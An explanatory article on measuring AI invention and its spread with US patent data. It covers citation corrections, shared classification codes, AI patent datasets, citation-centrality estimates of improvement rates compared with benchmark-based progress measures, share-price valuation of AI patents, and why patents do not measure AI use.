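Li and Bu then had three language models classify 1,544 places where these articles mention a patent, and kept the labels on which at least two agreed. Most mentions gave background information in a neutral tone, and more than half were in the introduction. Some articles reported using a patented method, and these mentions were more likely to be in the methods section. A researcher who counted every citation as a transfer of technology would treat a passing mention in an introduction the same as a method the scientists had used.

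Articles that cited patents received fewer citations from other papers, and slightly more from later patents, than similar articles that didn't. Li and Bu don't claim that citing a patent caused either difference. Articles on practical devices, for example, might be more likely both to cite patents and to interest inventors.

Scientists can build on patented technology without citing the patent. A researcher who builds on the transformer, for example, will normally cite *Attention Is All You Need* instead of Google's patent, because the paper is easier to read. The small number of citations from papers to patents is therefore a poor measure of how much AI research draws on technology from companies.

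### Correcting for missing citations

Recent patents have fewer forward citations because most of the patents that will cite them have not been granted yet. This truncation makes new AI inventions look less influential than older ones. The usual correction is to count only the citations each patent receives within a fixed period, such as five years after grant. If the data end in 2025, a five-year period excludes every patent granted after 2020, including all those granted since the release of ChatGPT.

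Counting citations over a fixed period does not correct for changes in how many citations patents make. The average US patent made 4.7 citations in 1975 and 10.7 in 1999, according to Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg's *The NBER Patent Citations Data File*. A newer patent could therefore receive more citations than an older one simply because the patents issued after it cited more.

Researchers often adjust for this by dividing each patent's citations by the average for patents from the same year and field. A patent with 15 citations scores 1.5 if the average is 10. This works well for finding the most influential AI patents of a given year, but not for showing whether AI as a whole has become more influential, because the average AI patent will score 1 every year. For that question, the comparison group should include patents from all fields.

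A researcher can reduce the influence of very long reference lists by dividing each citation's weight by the number of references in the citing patent. A citation from a list of 200 then counts for one-twentieth as much as a citation from a list of 10. A researcher can also use a statistical model to estimate the effects of year, field and age together, but it can be hard to separate a change in citation habits from a real change in the importance of inventions.

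Truncation can also affect a patent's measured generality. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse report that citations decline with age faster in electronics than in chemistry or mechanical engineering. Suppose an AI patent will eventually receive 60 citations from computing and 40 from chemistry, giving a generality of 0.48. If half of the computing citations but only a fifth of the chemistry citations appear in the first five years, the patent will have 30 and 8 at that point, and a generality of only 0.33. Counting only the citations from each patent's first five years makes comparisons between patents from different years fairer, but it misses much of the slower spread into chemistry.

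## Shared codes as evidence of AI's spread across fields

Citations link separate patents, but a single patent can link two fields if it has codes for both, which is called co-classification. For example, if a patent on finding tumours in lung scans has one CPC code for neural networks and another for medical diagnosis, a researcher can count it as a link between AI and medicine. The codes are available when the patent office publishes the document, whereas forward citations can take years to appear. But shared codes are evidence only that whoever classified the patent thought it belonged in both fields, and hospitals may never use the invention.

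### AI patents by field

For each broad section of the CPC, Hötte and colleagues calculated the share of patents in each of their four AI sets that had a code in that section.

| CPC section | Keywords | Citations to AI research | WIPO | Original AIPD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human necessities, including medicine (A) | 15% | 18% | 8% | 8% |
| Operations and transport, including vehicles and robots (B) | 31% | 5% | 11% | 4% |
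| Chemistry and metallurgy (C) | 3% | 16% | 1% | 1% |
| Physics, including computing (G) | 66% | 75% | 95% | 79% |
| Electricity (H) | 25% | 26% | 27% | 33% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one patent can have codes in several sections. The link between AI and chemistry depends almost entirely on the method used to identify AI patents. The citation method finds about 28,000 AI patents in chemistry and the AIPD only about 6,000, although the AIPD set is more than three times as large overall. The citation set includes many biotechnology patents, which often come from academic inventors. A patent on a new protein could count as an AI patent because it cites one machine-learning paper.

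### Observed and expected links

As with citations, raw counts favour large fields. Researchers therefore compare the number of AI patents in a field with the number they would expect if AI patents were spread at random:

expected number = AI patents × patents in the field ÷ all patents

Suppose the USPTO grants 100,000 patents in a year and 10,000 of them are AI.

| Field | All patents | AI patents observed | AI patents expected | Observed ÷ expected |
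|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine | 10,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Vehicles | 4,000 | 800 | 400 | 2.0 |
| Chemistry | 15,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 0.2 |

Medicine has the most AI patents, but slightly fewer than expected by chance for a field of its size. Vehicles have twice as many as expected. The ratio of actual to expected AI patents equals AI's share of the field's patents (20% for vehicles) divided by its share of all patents (10%).

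The ratio works well for comparing fields in the same year but badly for comparing years, because its maximum falls as AI's share of all patents grows. The UK government's analysis of US patents found that this share rose from 5.2% in 2014 to 20.3% in 2023. A field in which half of all patents involved AI in both years would have seen its ratio fall from 9.6 to 2.5. AI's share of the field is a better measure of trends. The ratio is also unreliable for very small fields. In a field with 20 patents, the expected number of AI patents would be two, so two extra would double the ratio.

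### From 9% of subclasses to more than half

The best-known figures on the spread of AI in US patents come from the USPTO's *Inventing AI* and its later updates. Patents containing AI appeared in about 9% of technologies in 1976 and in more than 50% by 2020, according to the USPTO's *Latest updates on artificial intelligence and intellectual property* (2023).

Toole and colleagues treated each CPC subclass, such as B60G for vehicle suspensions, as a technology. For each year, they divided the number of subclasses with AI patents by the number with any patents, which averaged 609. They counted only granted patents and used only the first code on each, which represents the invention as a whole. Their measure therefore combines an AI label with a single code and does not use shared codes, so changes in how many secondary codes patents receive do not affect it. But it does not count a lung-scan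 patent under medicine if the patent's first code is for image analysis.

A subclass counted only if it had at least two AI patents in a year, and 42.3% of subclasses met this threshold in 2018. Including subclasses with a single AI patent would have raised the share by about 14 percentage points in an average year, but Toole and colleagues considered such isolated patents random noise. Requiring ten AI patents would have cut the 2018 share to 21.7%, so AI was a regular presence in only about half of the subclasses counted that year.

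Growth in patenting could also explain much of the rise. The USPTO granted about five times as many utility patents in 2020 as in 1976. Suppose every subclass had 40 patents in the early year and 200 in the late one, and that each patent in either year had a 1% chance of being an AI patent. About 6% of subclasses would have at least two AI patents in the early year and 60% in the late one. That is a larger rise than the USPTO found, even though AI's share of patents did not change in any field.

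Real subclasses range from one patent a year to more than 31,000, which would probably weaken this effect. AI's share of patents has also risen under every method, so some of the spread is real. A researcher could separate the real spread from this effect by drawing a random sample of, say, 50,000 patents from each year and counting the subclasses that contain AI patents in each sample.

A subclass can also be counted as containing AI because some of its patents were wrongly labelled. A quarter of the subclasses in the data had more than 186 patents in a given year. If a model wrongly labelled 1% of patents as AI, a subclass of that size with no AI patents would have a 56% chance of getting at least two labels. In the USPTO's test, the model wrongly labelled 22 of 328 documents, or 6.7%. If those errors were spread evenly over all fields, far more than 42% of subclasses would have counted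 in 2018, so the errors are probably concentrated in computing and control.

The measured spread also depends on how broadly AI is defined. The table shows how many documents, excluding duplicates, the original model assigned to each type of AI, and how many subclasses had at least two such patents in some year from 1976 to 2018.

| Component | Documents | Subclasses reached |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planning and control | 543,892 | 572 |
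| Knowledge processing | 491,487 | 559 |
| Machine learning | 105,334 | 443 |
| Vision | 209,489 | 429 |
| AI hardware | 268,845 | 406 |
| Evolutionary computation | 27,577 | 311 |
| Natural language processing | 91,475 | 233 |
| Speech | 51,405 | 225 |

Machine learning reached 443 subclasses by itself, so the spread does not come only from older control engineering. But the two broadest components (planning and control, and knowledge processing) reached over 100 more.

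Evolutionary computation has the fewest documents, yet it appears in more subclasses than natural language processing, which has over three times as many documents. One explanation is that engineers in many fields use genetic algorithms to optimise designs. Another is that the model's labels are unreliable. It was trained on very few positive examples, and most of the documents it labelled scored close to the 50% threshold. If its mistakes are scattered across many fields, they would make evolutionary computation look more general than it is.

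The figures for different years are not fully comparable either. The rise from 42.3% in 2018 to more than 50% in 2020 is very fast compared with the previous four decades. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) trends in U.S. patents*, a set of slides by Pairolero (2022), contains the update to 2020. Its chart notes give the classification file used, from April 2021, but not the minimum number of AI patents required per subclass. If the update required only one, that alone could account for the jump.

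The USPTO's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) reports a still higher figure, 60% for 2023. This figure counts applications, whereas the earlier ones count grants, and it uses Pairolero and colleagues' updated model, which labels more documents as AI than the original did. Plotting 9%, 42%, 50% and 60% as a single series would therefore exaggerate the recent acceleration by an unknown amount.

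### More fields overall, fewer in each patent

Hötte and colleagues used shared codes to examine whether AI complements inventions in many other fields, as economists expect of a general purpose technology. They measured this by the share of all CPC classes that appear in each set of AI patents and by the average number of classes on each patent.

The original AIPD set covers the most classes, between 70% and 90% of those that exist. But its patents have the fewest classes each.

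| Average per patent | Keywords | Citations to AI research | WIPO | Original AIPD | All US patents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sections | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| Classes | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.43 | 1.54 |
| Subclasses | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.05 | 1.64 | 1.80 |

The reversal occurs because the AIPD set is about eleven times as large as the keyword set, so it will reach more classes even if each of its patents stays within one field. A thousand patents with one code each can cover hundreds of classes, while fifty patents with two codes each can cover at most a hundred. The share of classes covered measures how widely the whole set is scattered. The number per patent is closer to what economists mean by complementarity, because it reflects how often one invention combines several fields.

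Whether AI patents span more subclasses than the average US patent depends on the method used to identify them. Those in the AIPD span fewer, while those in the other three sets span more. AIPD patents have codes in an average of 1.27 sections, so at least 73% of them have codes in only one. The codes on those patents cannot be evidence of a link between, say, computing and medicine.

The 70–90% coverage figure and the USPTO's 42.3% for 2018 both rely on the same model, and they differ mostly because of their counting rules. Hötte and colleagues needed only one AI patent to count a class as covered, and they counted every code on a patent, while the USPTO counted only the first. Their range also includes results for the CPC's 136 broad classes, which are easier to cover than its 674 subclasses.

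From about 2010, the three smaller sets began to cover many more classes, again partly because the sets were growing. The number of classes per patent is better evidence of AI's spread because it does not rise automatically with the size of the set. It increased for all four sets in the second half of the decade, and most for WIPO's.

### Links that come from the coding system

Fields differ in how many codes their patents receive. In Hötte and colleagues' data, biochemistry and genetic engineering patents have codes in 2.93 subclasses on average, compared with 1.81 for computing patents. A biochemistry patent therefore has more chances to share a code with any other field, including AI. Climate patents average 3.39 subclasses, largely because of their extra green tags.

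Classifiers' habits can also change over time. If they put a G06N code on 20 of every 100 medical AI patents in one year and on 40 a few years later, the measured link between AI and medicine doubles even though the inventions are the same. Code revisions can have a similar effect. Measuring the same trend for another computing technology, such as databases, would help show whether the increase is specific to AI codes or medical patents are getting more codes in general.

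Some codes combine AI with an application by definition. A61B 5/7267, for example, covers training a program to classify signals from the body, such as heartbeats. A patent with this code belongs to both AI and medicine, but a search that requires both a G06N code and a medical code would miss it if it had no G06N code. Suppose 300 of the 900 medical AI patents in the invented example have only the combined code. Without them, the observed number falls to 600 and the ratio from 0.9 to 0.6. If the researcher's AI list includes the code, every patent with it counts as a link between AI and medicine. The strength of the link then depends partly on how many such codes the patent offices have created for each field.

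A more serious problem arises when researchers use codes both to select AI patents and to measure how diverse those patents are. Patents with many codes are more likely to have one on the researchers' list. Suppose half of all patents have one code and half have four, and each code has a 5% chance of being on the list regardless of what the invention does. The list would include 5% of the one-code patents and 18.5% of the four-code patents. The selected patents would average 3.4 codes, compared with 2.5 for all patents, and so would look unusually diverse.

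This may help to explain why WIPO's set has the most subclasses per patent. It is the only one of the four that selects patents directly by code, and Hötte and colleagues also suggest that the method's design explains the result. The filter has the opposite effect at the broadest level, sections, because it concentrates on physics. 95% of WIPO's patents have a code in that section, and the set's average of 1.36 sections per patent is no higher than the average for US patents in general.

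The AIPD has a milder version of the problem, because Toole and colleagues used codes to find its positive examples, most of them in core areas of computing. The model may therefore be worse at recognising AI in a chemistry patent than in a software patent, which would make AI look less widespread than it is.

### Links found in the text

A text search for AI techniques can link a patent to AI even when the patent has no AI code, such as a chemical process patent that describes a neural network but has only chemistry codes. Text can also show which technique is spreading, which a table based on G06N as a whole would hide. The UK government searched US patents from 2014 to 2023 for 41 terms and found that convolutional neural networks were rare in many fields but extremely important in some areas of chemistry.

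AI patents were most concentrated in physics and electricity, with newer concentrations in human necessities, operations and transport, and chemistry. These fields come from CPC codes, so the text search affects only which patents count as AI. It doesn't correct errors when classifiers place an invention in the wrong field or omit a secondary code.

The choice of terms matters as much as the choice of codes in a code-based study. One of the 41 terms, "algorithm", appeared in 65% of the patents counted as AI in 2023. Many patents describe algorithms unrelated to AI, such as a fixed procedure for adjusting the temperature in a reactor. In 2023 the average AI patent contained 3.7 of the terms, but only 2.6 excluding "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence".

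A search for a general term such as "neural network" will normally also match "convolutional neural network", so a patent that uses one technique can appear to combine two. Common terms also appear together by chance. In 2023, 39,634 of the 65,852 AI patents mentioned machine learning and 32,981 mentioned neural networks. Even if the two were unrelated, about 19,850 patents would mention both. The observed-to-expected ratio is therefore as useful for terms as for codes.

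Text searches also pick up passing mentions of a technique. If lawyers in every field began adding such mentions to broaden their patents, AI would appear to spread across all fields at once. Searching only the claims would remove many of these mentions, but it would miss inventions whose claims describe the result without naming the technique.

Combining codes and text can help separate AI that is part of an invention from AI that merely appears alongside it. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) used CPC codes, keywords and text mining to divide patent families worldwide into core AI, traditional robots and robots with AI built in. Patenting of traditional robots grew gradually from 1980 to 2019, while patenting of robots with AI built in accelerated sharply from the early 2010s. A count of all robot patents would have combined the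 two trends.

Guidetti and colleagues then tested whether core AI and AI-enhanced robots had a stable long-run relationship. They found a strong one in China and a weaker one in the United States, which they interpret as closer integration of the two fields in China. But two series can also move together because the same subsidies or patenting targets drive both. Checking whether robot makers were building on core AI would require reading a sample of the robot patents or tracing what they cite.

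## What patent data say about AI progress and diffusion

Forecasters use patent data to judge how much effort goes into AI invention, how fast AI improves, how much it is worth to its owners and how widely people use it. These can change independently. *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee, 2024) points out that wind turbines have more US patents than MRI scanners (2,493 against 1,769), yet MRI has improved much faster.

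### Inventive effort and AI-assisted filing

Patent counts work best as a measure of effort, because fields with more research spending tend to produce more patents. But AI may now be weakening that relationship, because engineers can use language models to suggest designs and lawyers can use them to draft applications.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on drafting, at $10,000 per application. If AI tools cut the cost to $8,000, the same budget pays for 125 applications instead of 100. The number of applications rises by 25% because the company now files applications for ideas it would previously have dropped. If the tools help its engineers invent more, the extra patents reflect real inventions, but the count still overstates the growth in effort.

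AI tools could also distort labels and links, by adding AI terms to the text and finding more prior art to cite.

Evidence on the size of these effects is limited. The best-known figure comes from a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, which reported a 39% rise in patent filings among materials scientists who used an AI tool. MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data. IFI CLAIMS reported a sharp fall in US applications in 2025, but AI tools could have raised filings while other causes reduced the total.

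Programming gives an earlier signal, because code becomes public much sooner than patent applications. *AI software progress*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, includes a study of contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The share of working days on which they merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Patent drafting may not have changed as much, but if it had, filings would be a poor measure of effort.

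The USPTO has also changed its rules on AI-assisted inventions. Only a human can be an inventor under US law. Guidance from February 2024 required a human to have contributed significantly to each claim, as judged by a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. In November 2025, the office replaced it with guidance that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. Under the new guidance, a person must have conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The joint-inventor test now applies only when several people worked on the invention.

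Some applicants may feel safer filing under the new guidance, but researchers cannot count the affected applications directly because patent records have no field for AI assistance. They could instead check whether applications per inventor, or per dollar of research spending, rose faster at companies that adopted AI tools early.

### Estimating improvement rates from citations

Most technologies improve roughly exponentially over the long run:

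performance = starting performance × e^(K × years)

An improvement rate, K, of 0.35 means that performance doubles every two years, about the pace of Moore's law for computer chips. Christopher Magee of MIT began measuring such rates one technology at a time in 2003, and in 2010 saw that US patent records might offer a faster way, according to MIT News. In 2015 Benson and Magee published a model based on citations and publication dates. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports that the model explained 76% of the variation in improvement rates across 28 technologies.

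Triulzi and colleagues later found a more reliable predictor, the centrality of a field's patents in the US citation network. A central patent connects many earlier inventions to many later ones. Fields with central patents may improve faster because they can draw on advances made elsewhere. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count the chains of citations that pass through each patent. If 20 chains connect it to earlier patents and 30 connect it to later ones, it lies on 20 × 30 = 600 chains.
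2. Shuffle the citations at random 1,000 times and compare the real count with the shuffled ones. The shuffling preserves each patent's number of citations, their ages and the share that stay within its own class.
3. Rank each patent from 0 to 1 among patents granted in the same year.
4. Average the ranks of all the patents in the field to get X.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, convert X into an improvement rate:

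K = e^(6.217X − 4.974) × e^(σ²/2)

The second factor corrects for fitting the equation to logarithms. Rezazadegan and colleagues take σ to be the standard deviation of the patents' ranks, so the correction adds at most 13%. Without the correction, an average rank of 0.5 gives a K of 0.15, which means performance improves 17% a year. An average rank of 0.8 gives a K of 1.0, which means performance multiplies by 2.7 each year.

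The numbers in the equation come from 30 technologies with long records of measured performance. Centrality has a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of K across these technologies. Triulzi and colleagues also tested the approach by repeatedly fitting a model to 15 randomly chosen technologies and using it to predict the other 15. Centrality was more accurate and more stable over time than citation counts, but it left more than a third of the variation unexplained.

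A further problem for AI is that the method has been tested least on software. Researchers have rarely measured long-run improvement in software, so the equation relies mostly on data from physical technologies. Yet the 20 fields with the highest estimated improvement rates, out of Singh and colleagues' 1,757, all involve software.

Singh and colleagues also found that the number of patents in a field explained only about 2% of the variation in its estimated improvement rate. This weak relationship is partly a product of the method, because the shuffling adjusts for the size of patent classes. Still, the result doesn't support the common assumption that a field with many patents must be improving quickly.

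### Rates for fields close to machine learning

Singh and colleagues defined each field as the overlap between a class in the old US system and a subclass in the international one. They describe the 50 largest fields, the 20 fastest and the 20 slowest, and none of these is core machine learning. The closest are image analysis and a field of 123 patents that have codes from the international subclass G06N but mostly concern presenting information on the web. If the old US class for AI, 706, forms a field with G06N, that field's K must be below 1.42, because it is not among the 20 fastest.

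Rezazadegan and colleagues applied the method directly to AI. They adapted the OECD's 2020 search rules and found 19,978 US patents granted up to September 2020.

| Field | Estimated by | Patents up to | K | Growth in performance per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image analysis and watermarking | Singh and colleagues | 2015 | 0.42 | 1.5-fold |
| Presenting information on the web (G06N) | Singh and colleagues | 2015 | 1.82 | 6.2-fold |
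| Computer vision | Rezazadegan and colleagues | 2020 | 0.47 | 1.6-fold |
| Robotics | Rezazadegan and colleagues | 2020 | 0.59 | 1.8-fold |
| Speech processing | Rezazadegan and colleagues | 2020 | 0.72 | 2.1-fold |
| Rule-based machine learning | Rezazadegan and colleagues | 2020 | 0.92 | 2.5-fold |
| Dialogue | Rezazadegan and colleagues | 2020 | 1.20 | 3.3-fold |
| Natural language generation | Rezazadegan and colleagues | 2020 | 1.96 | 7.1-fold |

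Singh and colleagues report K, an exponential growth rate, as a percentage, which is easy to misread. Their 182.3% for the web field is a K of 1.823, which means performance grows 6.2-fold a year. An ordinary increase of 182.3% would be 2.8-fold.

Rule-based machine learning, in which a program learns explicit rules from data, had the highest improvement rate of any AI technique. Neural networks and deep learning improved more slowly than average. Rezazadegan and colleagues concluded that a shortage of computing power could slow deep learning, and that deep learning research should borrow from faster-improving methods.

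Natural language generation had the highest rate of all, and it now relies almost entirely on deep learning. Deep learning therefore looks slow when researchers group patents by technique and very fast when they group them by purpose. Patents often combine several technologies, so a patent's centrality may also come from a part of the invention unrelated to AI.

### Comparison with measured AI progress

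Researchers also measure AI progress directly, for example by estimating how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks for 179 models on a single scale. It estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, but its results ranged from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction.

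Other estimates vary just as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three that imply a reduction of about three- to fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, and forecasts about a 20-fold reduction over the next year.

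| What changes each year | Source | Estimate | Equivalent K |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Compute needed for a given capability falls | *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) | 2- to 6-fold | 0.7–1.8 |
| Compute needed for a given capability falls | Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1–50) | 1.8 |
| Compute needed to match an existing capability falls | MIRI | 20-fold (range 2–200) | 3.0 |
| Length of tasks that AI can complete grows | Ho and colleagues | 7.6-fold | 2.0 |
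| Compute used to train the largest models grows | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5-fold | 1.6 |

The task-length row uses the time a human would need for the same task. Ho and colleagues obtained it by converting their capability scores.

The patent estimate for natural language generation (1.96) almost matches the measured growth in task length (2.0). The match is weak evidence that the method works, because another measure would give a different value. Multiplying Ho and colleagues' sixfold efficiency gain by the fivefold growth in training compute gives a 30-fold increase in effective compute each year, or a K of 3.4. The measured values range from 0.7 to 3.4, so a forecaster could find support for several of the patent estimates and evidence against the others.

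The low ranking of deep learning is harder to defend. Later progress in language models came mainly from deep learning, and there was no comparable advance in rule-based machine learning, so the patent ranking would have misled investors choosing between the two.

The method also assumes that K stays constant, but AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Progress was roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as among other models. On Epoch's general capability index, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 by September 2026. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers,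 so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

The estimates use patents that predate reasoning models. Adding newer patents would improve the estimates only gradually, because the equation averages over all of a field's patents, so a recent breakthrough would barely change the average.

An average also gives little weight to a single exceptional invention. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data, a kind of training know-how that patent claims usually leave out. The gain also depends on the scale of training. One estimate puts it at 22,000-fold over ten years, but it could be as little as 20-fold for very small training runs. Patent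 citations do not show how much compute a developer has, so they cannot distinguish between these cases.

Centrality may still be useful for comparing broad fields. Rezazadegan and colleagues found that AI as a whole had a higher estimated rate of improvement than 29 of the 30 technologies with measured rates, which fits its rapid progress. But the method is not accurate enough to forecast how capable AI will be in a given year.

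### What investors think AI patents are worth

Fang and colleagues estimated what patents are worth to their owners using a method that Kogan and colleagues published in 2017. It measures how much a company's share price moves, relative to the market, in the days around a patent's grant. Suppose a company worth $50 billion gains 0.1% more than the market, or $50 million, after receiving five patents on the same day. The method would value each patent at $10 million, before adjusting for ordinary share-price noise and for the chance that investors already expected the grant.

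By this measure, AI patents are worth more on average than other patents in both the United States and China, and in every type of AI that Fang and colleagues examined. The US premium is largest in machine learning, planning and language processing, and smaller in vision and speech. Fang and colleagues argue that the Chinese premium would be hard to explain if companies patented AI only to get subsidies.

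However, the premium may have more to do with who owns AI patents than with the inventions. The method divides a company's gain on a given day equally among the patents it was granted that day, so an AI patent and a packaging patent granted to IBM on the same day receive the same value. AI patents can receive higher values only if they go to different companies or are granted on different days. A 0.1% gain also adds 100 times as much value at a $2 trillion company as at a $20 billion one, and some of the largest companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, own many AI patents. Comparing days with many and few AI grants at the same company would remove much of this effect.

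Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 raised the market value of AI patents, and that companies then shifted more of their inventive effort towards AI.

The initial rise in value came from investors changing their view of what AI would be worth. It cannot have come from better inventions, because the patents granted in the months after the release came from applications filed well before it. Share prices can therefore reflect a change in AI's prospects long before patent counts do, but they also fall when enthusiasm fades. The shift in effort more directly reflects a change in what companies do, although changes in how they write patent applications could exaggerate it.

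### Why patents do not measure use

The USPTO found AI in 60% of technology subclasses in 2023, whereas surveys find that a much smaller share of businesses use it. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In late 2025 it widened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 17%. The results of worker surveys depend on how often a person must use AI to count as a user. In mid-2025 Gallup found that 40% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 8% used it daily.

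These percentages have different denominators, so subtracting one from another is meaningless. Suppose a field has 1,000 companies, and one of them obtains two AI patents. The USPTO usually counts AI as having reached a field once the field has at least two AI patents, so this field would count even if the other 999 companies never use AI. The company with the patents may not use it either. It might have filed to block a competitor, or dropped the product after a failed trial. A hospital device could need years of testing before doctors are allowed to use it.

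Patent data can miss the spread of AI when companies buy it from a supplier. A law firm, school or restaurant can use a chatbot every day without inventing anything. Even if a million businesses subscribe to the same service, the patent record contains only the supplier's inventions. As AI products become easier to buy, use could grow quickly while patenting in the customers' fields stays flat.

Fang and colleagues measured geographic spread as the share of AI patents from outside the ten places with the most early AI patents. In the United States, this share rose from 28% in 1981 to about 48% in 2010, then hardly changed through 2023. In China, it nearly doubled to about 26%. These figures are based on where patent owners are located, so they don't measure where AI is used. For example, a program patented by a San Francisco company counts only toward San Francisco, even if people use it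 in every state.

### Choosing an indicator

| Question | Most useful patent indicator | Delay | Data to use alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much effort goes into AI invention? | AI share of each company's applications, by filing date | Usually 18 months after the first filing | Research spending, number of researchers, scientific papers |
| How fast is AI improving? | Citation centrality, for ranking broad fields only | Three years after grant, or at grant if based on cited patents | Benchmark scores, training compute, cost of a given capability |
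| How much is AI worth to its owners? | Share-price reaction to grants | Days after grant, often years after filing | Licence income, product revenue, patent renewals |
| How widely do people use AI? | AI applications by field of use, as an early sign of new products | Usually 18 months after the first filing, with an unknown gap before use | Surveys of businesses and workers, sales and usage records |

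Singh and colleagues waited three years after grant so that each patent had time to collect citations. Rezazadegan and colleagues avoided this wait by using the centrality of the patents that each AI patent cites. Both approaches are slower than benchmarks. In simulations with benchmark data, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months. But their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so its results are more useful as a reason to investigate further than as proof.

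Renewals are a useful check on estimates of patent value based on share prices because they also cover universities and unlisted companies. US owners must pay fees about 4, 8 and 12 years after grant to keep a patent in force. An owner who pays presumably thinks the patent is worth more than the fee, although the decision does not show how much more.

Researchers could test whether patents predict AI use, which is still an open question. They could calculate the AI share of patent applications filed in 2022 for each industry, then check whether industries with higher shares had larger increases in surveyed AI use by 2026. The test should adjust for how much each industry already used AI in 2022, since computing companies are likely to rank high on both patents and use.
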